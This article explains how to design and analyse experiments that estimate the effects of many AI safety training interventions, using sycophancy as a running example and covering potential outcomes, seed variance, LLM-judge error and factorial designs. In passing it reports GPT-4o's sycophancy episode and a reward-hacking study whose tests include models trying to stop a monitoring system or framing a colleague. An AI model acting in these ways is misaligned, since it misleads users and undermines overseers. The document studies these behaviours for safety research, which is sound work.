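# Estimating the Effects of Many AI Safety Interventions in One Study

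## What it means to estimate many effects in one study

A developer who wants a language model to behave more safely can change its training in many ways, such as adding candid answers to the training data, removing flattering ones, reweighting the reward signals, or stopping training earlier. Each such change is an intervention. Developers often have dozens of candidates but a budget for only a limited number of training runs, and they can rarely tell from theory which interventions will help. Estimating many effects in one study means using one common set of runs to work out how each intervention changes the model's behaviour. The methods come mostly from causal inference, econometrics and the design of experiments, and have only recently been applied to language models.

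Companies that train models routinely face this problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff often test many minor adjustments to the training process of ChatGPT's model independently, then combine them in a single model and evaluate it for launch. One such update, released on 25 April 2025, made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please the user at the expense of good advice. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic.

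When training runs take little compute, a study can test more candidate interventions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents invent and test training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150 that the agents scored.

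### An invented study

The following invented study serves as a running example. A team has 15 candidate interventions against sycophancy. Each changes how a model is fine-tuned, meaning how an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. The team works with one small model and has a budget of 96 runs. A run is one complete training of the model with stated settings and one random seed. The seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Runs that receive the same intervention form an arm, and runs that receive none form the control arm.

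The outcome is the behaviour that the team measures in the trained model. Here it is the sycophancy rate, the share of 500 test prompts on which the model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. Without any intervention, the rate averages 30 per cent.

Two runs with identical settings will still get different scores. In the example, these scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The seed contributes 3.4 points, because training takes a slightly different course each time. The choice of prompts contributes about 2.05 points, because when the true rate is 30 per cent, the rate measured on 500 randomly drawn prompts has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 500). Independent variances add, so the total is √(3.4² + 2.05²) ≈ 4 points. Testing on more prompts would reduce only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

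The figure of 3.4 points is plausible, but a real team would have to measure its own. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models on the same data with the same settings and five different seeds, then counted how often each one complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Five draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about four points would typically span those nine points, though the most extreme case overstates the usual variation. For tests of language understanding, which measure capability and not safety, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports variances in accuracy across five seeds of 12 to 18 on three tasks (standard deviations of 3.5 to 4.3 points) and close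 to zero on others.

### From a question to a quantity

The question "Does the data filter reduce sycophancy?" is too vague to answer with any set of runs. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain in *Causal Inference* that the causal effect of aspirin has no definite meaning until someone specifies the treatment and the comparison, such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five years against no aspirin. Similarly, a team testing a filter needs to specify how aggressive it is, which model it applies to, and what the comparison model trains on instead. These choices fix the estimand, the exact quantity the team wants to know, before anyone picks a method for estimating it.

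The standard way to write an estimand down uses potential outcomes. Take a single run and let Y(1) be the sycophancy rate that it would show with the filter and Y(0) the rate that it would show without. The effect on that run is Y(1) − Y(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of this difference over all the runs that the question concerns:

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

In the example, the average covers all the seeds the team might use to train this model under these settings. If the filter would lower the mean rate from 30 to 26 per cent, the average treatment effect is −4 percentage points.

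An intervention can change individual outcomes even if its average effect is zero. Hernán and Robins describe a hypothetical population of twenty in which a heart transplant kills six people who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died, so the average effect is zero. A training intervention could likewise help with some seeds and hurt with others.

For any one patient, we can observe only one of the two potential outcomes. A developer can train a model twice from the same seed, once with the filter and once without, and compare the results. But the difference is specific to that seed, and changing the data also changes the sequence of examples the seed produces. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence about the filter's effect on the next model the team trains, and the average difference over seeds is more useful.

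### Why random assignment identifies an effect

Comparing runs that had the filter with runs that did not can give a badly wrong estimate of the filter's effect. Suppose, in a separate example, that a company has records of 100 old runs. Half started from an older version of the model, with a sycophancy rate of 34 per cent, and half from a newer version, with a rate of 26 per cent. The filter changes neither rate, but engineers happened to use it in 40 of the 50 newer runs and only 10 of the 50 older ones. The filtered runs then average 27.6 per cent and the unfiltered runs 32.4 per cent, so a filter with no effect appears to lower sycophancy by almost five percentage points. The model version is a confounder because it influences both whether a run received the filter and how the trained model behaves.

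Had the engineers drawn lots, only chance could have put more of the newer runs on one side. The argument holds for every other feature of a run too, including features that nobody recorded. Hernán and Robins compare a potential outcome to a person's genes: it is there before the lot is drawn, so the lot cannot depend on it. Write A for the intervention that a run received and Y for its measured outcome. Then

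E[Y | A = a] = E[Y(a) | A = a] = E[Y(a)]

The left side is the mean score of the runs that received a, which the team can compute. The first step replaces the measured outcome with the potential outcome under a, because the two are the same for those runs. The second step relies on the lottery, which makes those runs a fair sample of all runs, apart from chance. Doing this for a = 1 and a = 0 and subtracting gives the average treatment effect. The design then identifies the effect, meaning that the assumptions and the distribution of the data together allow only one value for it. The estimate can still be imprecise, because chance imbalance can be large when there are few runs.

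Without a lottery, the same result needs three assumptions. Let X stand for everything the team recorded about a run before the intervention, such as the model version and the learning rate.

- Consistency: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). The outcome of a run that received a is its potential outcome under a. This fails if "the filter" covers two filters that different engineers wrote and that work differently. It also requires that one run's intervention leave the other runs alone, which fails if one run trains on text that another run's model produced.
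- No unmeasured confounding: Y(a) ⊥ A | X for every a, where ⊥ means "is independent of". Among runs with the same recorded features, the choice of intervention has nothing to do with how the run would have turned out.
- Positivity: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every a and every x that occurs. If engineers never used the filter on the older version, the records hold no information about what it does there.

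A properly run experiment secures the second and third assumptions by design, and a fixed recipe for each intervention mostly secures the first. With old records, the second assumption is the main concern because the records cannot confirm it. The company in the invented case is lucky because it knows the model version, and within each version the filtered and unfiltered runs score the same.

The assumptions carry over to many interventions at once. A becomes a list, A = (A₁, …, A_k), and Y(a) is the outcome under one complete combination. *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020) states the assumptions in this form, with an unobserved confounder U in place of X. Positivity is then a strong assumption, because it requires every combination to have some chance of occurring at every value of U.

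### One choice per run, or many switches

*Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments* (Kramer, Kennedy and Opper, 2026) treats two ways of assigning k interventions to n runs as different problems. Each run can receive one of the k interventions, or it can receive any combination of them, with each one either on or off, as in a factorial design.

If each run receives a single option, the team has only about n/k runs for each option. In the example, 15 interventions and a control make 16 arms of six runs each. The standard error measures how far off a comparison might be. It is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if the team repeated the whole study many times. For the difference between one arm and the control arm, it is 4 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 2.3 points, so an intervention that truly removes two points could easily seem to do nothing or to do harm.

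The same 96 runs can instead test all 15 switches at once, with each switch on in 48 runs and off in the other 48. Every run then counts towards all 15 comparisons. For example, a run with only switches 2, 5 and 9 on counts towards the "on" side for those three and the "off" side for the other twelve. If the assignment balances the other switches so that their effects cancel, the standard error for each switch falls to 4 × √(1/48 + 1/48), or about 0.8 points.

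Using switches instead of separate arms lowers the p-value for the same observed difference. Wasserstein and Lazar's *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which the American Statistical Association adopted in 2016, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The model here assumes that the filter has no effect and that scores vary normally. If the filtered runs score two points below the unfiltered ones, the p-value is about 0.39 with separate arms and about 0.014 with switches. Neither number is the probability that the filter has no effect, a misreading the statement explicitly warns against.

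Six runs per arm is low by the standards of the few people who have checked how many are needed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety, found that when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model, the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to data or recipe that it tested. Detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would have required about 11 seeds per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have required about 40.

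Better analysis alone can't fix the imprecision of separate arms either. The mean of an arm with n/k runs has a variance of σ² × k/n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Kramer and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can beat an error of order k/n without assuming some further structure, such as sparsity, where only a few of the interventions have any effect.

A drawback of switches is that they estimate a slightly different quantity. Separate arms estimate the filter's effect on a model that receives no other intervention, while switches estimate its main effect, which is its effect averaged over the settings of the other 14 interventions. About seven of those are on in a typical run. The two quantities are equal if effects add up, but they can differ if the filter interacts with another intervention, meaning that it does more or less when the other is present.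 Random assignment still identifies the main effect in that case, but a developer who plans to ship the filter alone may want its effect without the other interventions.

With 96 runs, the team cannot estimate all the interactions between interventions, or even all the pairwise ones, without further assumptions. Fifteen switches allow 32,768 combinations, and 96 runs can include at most 96 of them. If a fair coin sets each switch, every combination has a positive but tiny probability, which Kramer and colleagues call a near-violation of positivity. There are 105 pairwise interactions alone, more than the number of runs.

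The GPT-4o episode looks like a case of interaction, but it may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so each adjustment may have added a little that nobody measured, until the total became noticeable. A study that switched the adjustments on and off in different combinations and measured sycophancy could have distinguished between these explanations.

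Whichever structure the team picks, its study can mislead in five ways:

- Noise can make a useless intervention look good, because its runs happened to draw favourable seeds.
- Confounding can do the same, if the team used the intervention mainly in runs that would have scored well anyway.
- Interactions can make an effect in the study a poor guide to the effect in the combination that the developer finally ships.
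- Multiplicity means that 15 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 will raise 0.75 false alarms on average even if no intervention works.
- Selection favours luck as well as merit, so the best score tends to overstate the winner's effect (the winner's curse), as Chen and colleagues acknowledge for the best of their roughly 150 methods.

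## Choosing the outcome, the unit of analysis and the number of runs

The team in the example could measure outcomes other than the sycophancy rate, and its choice can change which interventions look good.

### Turning "safer" into a number

The simplest outcome is a behaviour rate, such as the sycophancy rate, but it treats every failure as equally bad. Fraser and colleagues counted how often their models complied with unsafe requests, and also used a classifier to score the toxicity of the answers to requests for hate speech. The small Llama model fulfilled more requests as training went on, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less. On one prompt, a Llama and a Mistral model were both counted as complying, although the Llama model's answer was essentially harmless.

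If the scorer gives each answer a grade, the rate also depends on where the researchers put the cut-off. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, a 2026 paper, moved the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned from 50 to 90. The rates changed, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same across four models and three tasks. Differences between arms may therefore depend less on the cut-off than the rates do. The team should still fix the cut-off before it sees any results, because otherwise it may pick one that favours the intervention it prefers.

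Rates close to 0 or 100 per cent have little room to move, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares rates in log-odds, where a rate p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). A fall from 30 to 26 per cent is a change of −0.20 on this scale, and so is a fall from 4 to 3.3 per cent. Log-odds make interventions comparable across tests with different starting rates, but they don't show how many failures an intervention prevents.

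Another way to put several tests on one scale is the share of the gap to perfect performance, which Chen and colleagues use:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

Lowering sycophancy from 30 to 26 per cent closes 13 per cent of the gap (4/30). If the rate had started at 5 per cent, a chance difference of one point would count as a fifth of the gap. The total also depends on how the tests are combined. With a geometric mean, the total is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an intervention that halves the failures on three tests and leaves a fourth unchanged scores the same as one that does nothing. With an arithmetic mean, a large gain on one test can offset a loss on another.

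A model can also reach a sycophancy rate of zero by never changing its answer, even when the user is right. The team therefore needs to limit how much an intervention may damage other abilities, though the limit protects only the abilities that the team tests. One rule is to decide on a tolerable loss first, say two points on a capability test, and to accept an intervention only if the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below it. This is safer than rejecting an intervention only if its 95 per cent confidence interval on the test lies wholly below the original model's. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70 per cent, each of those intervals extends four points either way, so a model can lose almost eight points and still pass, and a smaller test would allow an even larger loss.

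### When the scorer makes mistakes

Many studies use a language model as the judge of whether an answer is sycophantic or harmful. Let θ be the true rate of sycophantic answers. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sycophantic answers that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate that such a judge reports on average:

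p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If the judge makes the same kinds of error on two arms, A and B, subtracting one equation from the other gives

p_A − p_B = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × (θ_A − θ_B)

If the judge's error rates are the same with and without the intervention, its errors shrink the measured effect but preserve its direction, as long as the judge does better than chance. The true effect is multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, this factor is 0.85, so a true reduction of 4 percentage points is measured as 3.4 on average.

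The problem is much worse if the intervention changes the judge's error rates. Suppose the data filter leaves the true rate at 30 per cent but makes the model give in more subtly, so that the judge catches only 75 per cent of the sycophantic answers instead of 90. The reported rate falls from 30.5 to 26 per cent, so the filter appears to reduce sycophancy by 4.5 percentage points even though the true rate hasn't changed.

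Researchers can correct the reported rate by solving the first equation for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that q₁ and q₀ are unknown in practice, so researchers have to estimate them from answers that humans have labelled. Using one set of labels for every model takes less labelling but is risky. Fiedler compared two models on biology exam questions, which test capability, not safety. For one judge, the factor q₁ + q₀ − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. On these questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models gave a negative estimate with high confidence, although the true difference was positive. The team should therefore have people label a sample of answers from each arm, particularly any arm that seems to have worked. A weak judge remains a problem even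 then, because dividing by a small factor magnifies the noise.

Simple scoring rules can fail in the same way. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an early scorer treated the last option mentioned in a reply as the model's answer. This penalised models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong, and it gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. The researchers also found a three-point loss in commonsense reasoning in all 12 fine-tuned arms. When they asked for only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, so more runs with the original prompt would have made them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

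### Why the run is the unit

The team wants to know how training with the filter affects the resulting models, and each run produces one such model. All 500 prompts in a run go to the same model, so the same random seed affects all their results. With another thousand prompts, the team could measure that model more precisely, but it still couldn't predict how a model from another run would differ.

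Treating prompts as independent observations leads to false positives. Suppose the team trains one model with a useless filter and another without it, then tests the difference between their scores on 500 prompts each. If the team accounts only for variation between prompts, it will calculate a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the chance difference in scores. The true figure is 5.6, because scores also vary between training seeds. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the team would find a significant effect about 31 per cent of the time. With 10,000 prompts per model, it would do so about 79 per cent of the time, because more prompts shrink the calculated margin of error but don't reduce the difference between the two seeds.

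A simple model shows how much each source of chance contributes. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model from run i gives in on prompt j, and 0 if it doesn't:

Y_ij = μ + u_i + e_ij

Here μ is the arm's true mean rate, u_i is the amount by which run i's own rate departs from it, and e_ij is what remains for the individual prompt. The variances of u and e are σ²_run and σ²_prompt, and for now each run gets its own random prompts. Averaging over m prompts divides the variance of e by m but leaves u_i as it is, since every prompt in the run shares it. Averaging over r independent runs then divides both parts by r:

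Var(arm mean) = σ²_run / r + σ²_prompt / (r × m)

In the example, σ_run is 3.4 points, and σ_prompt is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 46 points. Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 lowers the standard deviation of a run's score from 4.0 to about 3.55 points, and no number of prompts can bring it below 3.4. Increasing the number of runs from six to 24 halves the standard error of the arm mean, from 1.6 to 0.8 points.

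Runs usually cost much more than prompts, of course. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

m = (σ_prompt / σ_run) × √(cost of a run / cost of a prompt)

The best number of prompts per run is about 430 if one training run costs as much as scoring 1,000 prompts, and about 1,350 if it costs as much as scoring 10,000.

### When all arms share the same prompts

Most teams would test every model on one fixed set of prompts. Some prompts are harder than others for every model. With a fixed set, the chance variation from this shared difficulty is the same in all arms, so it cancels when the team subtracts one arm's mean from another's.

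If differences in difficulty account for half of the prompt variance in the example, using a fixed set of prompts lowers the standard error of the difference between two arms of six runs from 2.3 to 2.1 points. The gain is small because most of the variance comes from the seeds. Using a fixed set also raises the standard error of each arm's own rate, as an estimate for prompts in general, from 1.6 to 2.1 points. If the set happens to be hard, every run has the same error, and further runs cannot average it away.

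The cancellation also assumes that the intervention works equally well on all prompts. If the filter helps mainly with medical questions, the estimated effect depends on how many of them are in the set. More runs would then estimate the filter's effect on those 500 prompts more precisely, but finding out whether it holds for other prompts would require adding more prompts.

### How much seeds matter in practice

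There is little evidence on how much results vary between seeds, and the variation differs widely from one outcome to another. The widest gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found, 0.73 against 0.82, came from a Llama model after four passes through one of two ordinary instruction datasets. But fine-tuning on either dataset raised harmfulness substantially in both that model and a Mistral model, so one seed might have been enough to detect the increase. The Llama models also behaved worse on average when they sampled their answers more randomly, but the ranges overlapped so much that researchers with one model each could have reached opposite conclusions.

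In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs with different seeds had accuracies of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but with only three runs, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7. The pattern looks more like an occasional bad run than an even scatter, and a standard deviation describes occasional bad runs poorly. In the same three runs, the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent, while the typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Because noise can differ this much between outcomes, a team can't use an estimate from one outcome for another.

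The only accuracy effect that held up in that study came from comparing whole runs. Six models that trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6 per cent, against 66.7 for nine that also trained on ordinary conversations. A permutation test, which checks how often randomly relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least this large, gave a p-value of 0.0008. But using the run as the unit doesn't remove confounding, and these runs also used different versions of the training data. When the researchers relabelled runs only within the same version, the p-value rose to 0.125, with just 16 possible arrangements.

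Højmark and colleagues found much closer agreement between runs. They train a model on invented documents about what its graders prefer, then check whether its behaviour follows those preferences. They repeated one such fine-tune five times and measured how often the model wrote Python lists in a particular style, which is a coding habit and not in itself a safety behaviour. The rates ranged from 82 to 88 per cent partway through training and from 82 to 86 per cent at the end. Each run had only 200 to 245 usable answers, so sampling error alone could produce a spread of almost six points, and the seeds may have added very little.

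That result is still a lower limit on the variation, because the five training sets shared 81 to 84 per cent of their documents. The test also covered only one setting, with an earlier version of the recipe. Højmark and colleagues relied on single runs elsewhere in the study, which seems reasonable because typical effects there were 30 to 60 points. Single runs would not be a reasonable choice for measuring an effect as small as a four-point reduction in sycophancy.

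Some teams repeat only the evaluation because they lack the resources to repeat the training. *SHARD* (2026), a study of a safety training method, sampled new answers five times from one trained model and acknowledged that this does not replace retraining with several seeds. Results can vary much more between training runs than between evaluations of the same model. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), evaluating the same model again changed its rate of stereotyped answers by 0.013 points, while training with three different seeds raised that rate by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 points over the original model. Repeating the evaluation alone would not have shown that the effect could double with another seed.

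### One study, analysed both ways

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) analysed the same results twice, first with evaluation samples as the unit and then with runs. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned more broadly. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, can prevent this broader misalignment. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether documents could have the same effect in advance.

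They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests that the model could pass by cheating. They completed four reinforcement learning runs per condition with the documents and five per condition without them.

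Their outcome was the average of ten misalignment scores. Eight came from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another in difficult scenarios and a judge grades the transcripts. The other two measured how often the model tried to stop a monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague. Petri's scores therefore had 80 per cent of the weight, although all eight came from the same set of conversations.

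For the main figure, Jose and Stastny pooled the evaluation samples from all runs in a condition. They calculated the error bars by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement to see how much the mean varies. They acknowledge that this can understate the variation between runs.

In an appendix, Jose and Stastny reduced each run to a single score and bootstrapped the runs instead. They also plotted every run separately and compared the conditions with permutation tests. The result that the documents made the misalignment worse still held. Reward hackers that had read the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while those given neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The p-value was 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs, and the comparison with inoculation prompting gave the same value. The document-trained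 model had already done badly on the monitoring test before it learned to hack, so they repeated both comparisons without that test, and the p-values rose to 0.016 and 0.024.

The second analysis is better, but it may still understate the uncertainty. The intervention was the document training, and the paper refers to a single model that received it. If all four reinforcement learning runs started from that model, they were all affected by the same chance variation in document training, much as all the prompts in a run are affected by the same seed. To estimate an intervention's effect, researchers need to repeat the training from the point where the intervention is introduced. The bootstrap intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because resampling four runs understates the variance of their mean by a quarter on average.

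### How many runs to plan for

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect that the team would regret missing. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses a standard formula for comparing two groups of n runs each:

n ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a run's score and Δ is the true effect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05, and 1.28 to a 90 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For the example study, the formula gives these numbers:

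| True reduction in sycophancy | Runs per group, 500 prompts each | Runs per group, 2,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 6 | 5 |
| 6 points | 10 | 8 |
| 4 points | 21 | 17 |
| 2 points | 84 | 67 |

With separate arms of six runs, the team can reliably detect only effects of about 7.5 points or more. If it uses switches, with 48 runs on each side, that minimum falls to about 2.6 points. For very small groups, the formula slightly understates the minimum because it treats σ as known.

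In practice, the team has to estimate σ, and a small pilot study gives an imprecise estimate. The three seeds in the low-resource-language study give an interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points, which implies that detecting the study's largest effect, 6.3 points, could take from 3 to about 400 runs per arm. A study with many arms can estimate σ more precisely because it can pool the variation within every arm. With 16 arms of six runs and an estimate of 4 points, the 95 per cent interval would be about 3.5 to 4.7 points, provided that scores vary equally in all arms and are roughly normally distributed.

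## Assigning interventions to training runs separately or in combination

The advantage of switches over separate arms grows with the number of interventions. If a team divides N runs equally among k interventions and a control, each of the k + 1 arms gets N/(k + 1) runs. The difference between one arm and the control then has a variance of

σ² × (k + 1)/N + σ² × (k + 1)/N = 2σ² × (k + 1)/N

In a balanced factorial design, each intervention is on in N/2 runs and off in the other N/2, however many interventions there are. The variance of an estimated effect is therefore

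σ² × 2/N + σ² × 2/N = 4σ²/N

Dividing the first variance by the second gives (k + 1)/2. With one intervention, the two designs are identical and the ratio is 1. With the 15 interventions in the example, the ratio is 8, so the standard error falls from 2.31 to 0.82 points. To get the same precision from separate arms, the team would need 768 runs, 48 in each of 16 arms.

### Choosing controls for separate arms

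A team that prefers separate arms can recover some precision by enlarging the control arm, because every comparison uses it. With k interventions, n runs for each and c runs for the control, each comparison has a variance of σ² × (1/n + 1/c). For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is smallest when c = √k × n. In the example, this gives about 5 runs for each intervention and 21 for the control, and the standard error falls from 2.31 to 1.99 points.

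A larger control arm also makes the 15 estimates less dependent on each other. If the control runs draw unfavourable seeds, every intervention looks better than it is. The correlation between any two estimates is 0.5 with equal arms and about 0.19 with 21 control runs.

Some safety studies give each intervention its own control instead. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model misbehave more broadly. All but one of its harmful datasets have a matched control dataset with the same prompts, domain and format but different answers. Comparing the two separates the effect of the answers from the effect of fine-tuning on, say, computer code. Across 104 control models, the average shift on the study's measure was close to zero (−0.023). But one Ministral model shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while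 no other control exceeded 0.090. For that model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any code.

Matched controls add arms to a study, which leaves fewer runs for each. The example study would need 30 arms with three runs each, giving a standard error of about 3.3 points. Matched controls make sense when the expected effects are large, or when comparison with a shared control would estimate the wrong effect.

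### How a factorial design separates effects

Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) set out the statistician Frank Yates's definitions from the 1930s in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*. Take two interventions, the data filter (A) and a set of candid answers added to the training data (B). Suppose the mean sycophancy rate is (1) = 30 per cent with neither intervention, a = 26 per cent with only the filter, b = 27 per cent with only the candid answers, and ab = 25 per cent with both.

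The filter lowers sycophancy by four points alone and by two points when the candid answers are present. Its main effect is the average of the two:

A = ½ × [(ab − b) + (a − (1))] = ½ × [(−2) + (−4)] = −3

The interaction is half of the difference between them:

AB = ½ × [(ab − b) − (a − (1))] = ½ × [(−2) − (−4)] = +1

The filter's effect alone is A − AB, or −4, and its effect alongside the candid answers is A + AB, or −2. The definition of the interaction includes a factor of one half, so an interaction of one point means that turning on one intervention changes the other's effect by two points. Yates included this factor so that the main effects and the interaction would all have the same standard error.

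With more interventions, it helps to write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1. Each intervention then has a column of +1s and −1s, with one entry per run. The column for an interaction is the entry-by-entry product of the columns of the interventions involved. To estimate any effect, the team takes the average outcome of the runs where its column is +1 and subtracts the average of the runs where it is −1.

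This works when the columns are balanced against each other. Each of the other switches must be on in half of the runs with the filter on and in half of the runs with it off. The main effect of each of those switches then contributes equally to both averages and cancels when the team subtracts them.

An ordinary regression on these columns gives the same estimates, except that each coefficient is half the effect. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that inference from the regression is equivalent to inference based on the random assignment, so the team can use standard regression software.

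### Running only a fraction of the combinations

Fifteen interventions that can each be on or off have 32,768 combinations, too many to train. A well-chosen fraction of these combinations still has each intervention on in half the runs, but it makes some effects impossible to tell apart.

Suppose the team adds a third intervention, C, but can afford only four combinations. It runs every combination of A and B, and turns C on whenever A and B have the same setting. The column for C is then the product of the columns for A and B. If C has no effect at all, the rates are the same as before:

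| A | B | C = AB | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 30 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 26 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 27 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 25 |

The average is 27.5 per cent with C on and 26.5 per cent with it off, so C appears to raise sycophancy by one percentage point. That difference actually comes from the interaction between A and B. The effect of C and the AB interaction are aliases, so this design can estimate only their sum. Repeating the same four combinations with more seeds would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate the two effects.

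The team can work out all the aliases from one equation. Multiplying a column by itself gives a column of +1s, which statisticians write as I. Multiplying both sides of C = AB by C therefore gives the defining relation, I = ABC. The team can then find the alias of any effect by multiplying both sides of the defining relation by that effect and dropping any letter that appears twice. For example, multiplying by A gives A = BC, and multiplying by B gives B = AC.

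A larger design has several such products of letters, called words, in its defining relation. The length of the shortest word is the design's resolution:

- Resolution III: main effects can be aliases of pairwise interactions, as in the four-run design.
- Resolution IV: main effects are separate from pairwise interactions, but pairwise interactions can be aliases of each other.
- Resolution V: main effects and pairwise interactions are all separate from each other. Pairwise interactions can still be aliases of three-way interactions, in which the interaction between two interventions depends on a third.

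### A design for the 15 interventions

The team can test its 15 interventions in exactly 96 runs by training 32 combinations with three seeds each. It switches five interventions, A to E, on and off in all 32 possible combinations. It then sets each of the other ten by the product of three of these five: F = ABC, G = ABD, H = ABE, J = ACD, K = ACE, L = ADE, M = BCD, N = BCE, O = BDE and P = CDE. Each intervention is on in 16 combinations, or 48 runs.

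The shortest words, such as ABCF, have four letters, so the design has resolution IV. For every combination of settings, it also contains the one with every switch reversed. Reversing every switch changes the sign of each main effect's contribution but leaves the product of any two switches unchanged, so pairwise interactions cancel out of the main effect estimates.

The design cannot separate the pairwise interactions from each other. The 105 pairs fall into 15 groups of seven, and the team can estimate only the total for each group. One of the groups is

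AB = CF = DG = EH = JM = KN = LO

A large estimate for this group could come from any of the seven pairs, and a small one may mean that two large interactions with opposite signs cancelled out. If the team suspects that the filter interacts with the candid answers, it should assign the letters so that the other six pairs in that pair's group are unlikely to interact. Each main effect is also an alias of 28 three-way interactions, which the team has to assume are small.

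A design that separated all the pairwise interactions among 15 interventions would need at least 121 different combinations, because it would have to estimate an average, 15 main effects and 105 interactions. This becomes feasible with fewer interventions. Walwyn and colleagues describe ENACT, an experiment in which 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff received feedback with some combination of six modifications. The researchers used 32 of the 64 possible combinations and could separate all the main effects and pairwise interactions if higher-order interactions were negligible.

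The three seeds for each combination let the team estimate the noise directly, by comparing runs with identical settings. If the estimated standard deviation is 4 points, its 95 per cent interval is about 3.4 to 4.8. With one seed for each combination, the team would have to infer the noise from the estimated effects.

### A factorial study of five model components

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a smaller design of this kind to test five published improvements to language models. The outcome was loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss measures capability, not safety. Each model had about 51 million active parameters and trained on about 300 million tokens.

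The five switches were an attention gate (G), the Muon optimiser (M), extra normalisation (S), mixture-of-experts layers (E), and a hybrid that replaced six of the eight attention layers with Gated DeltaNet (H). The defining relation, I = GMSEH, selects 16 of the 32 combinations: five with one switch on, ten with three, and one with all five. Sengupta trained each with two seeds, for 32 runs in the main comparison. The design has resolution V, so each main effect is aliased only with a four-way interaction.

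| Change | Effect on loss, first seed | Effect on loss, second seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | −0.0964 | −0.1001 | −0.0983 |
| Muon | −0.0486 | −0.0526 | −0.0506 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | −0.0369 | −0.0361 | −0.0365 |
| Extra normalisation | −0.0190 | −0.0198 | −0.0194 |
| Attention gate | +0.0021 | +0.0015 | +0.0018 |

Four of the five changes lowered the loss by more than the margin of error of 0.0043, adjusted for 15 comparisons. Six of the ten estimates for pairwise interactions also exceeded this margin. The largest, between Muon and the hybrid, was +0.0122, but the design cannot separate it from a three-way interaction. If that three-way interaction was zero, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 without the hybrid and by about 0.038 with it. The gains were still mostly additive, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss at both seeds.

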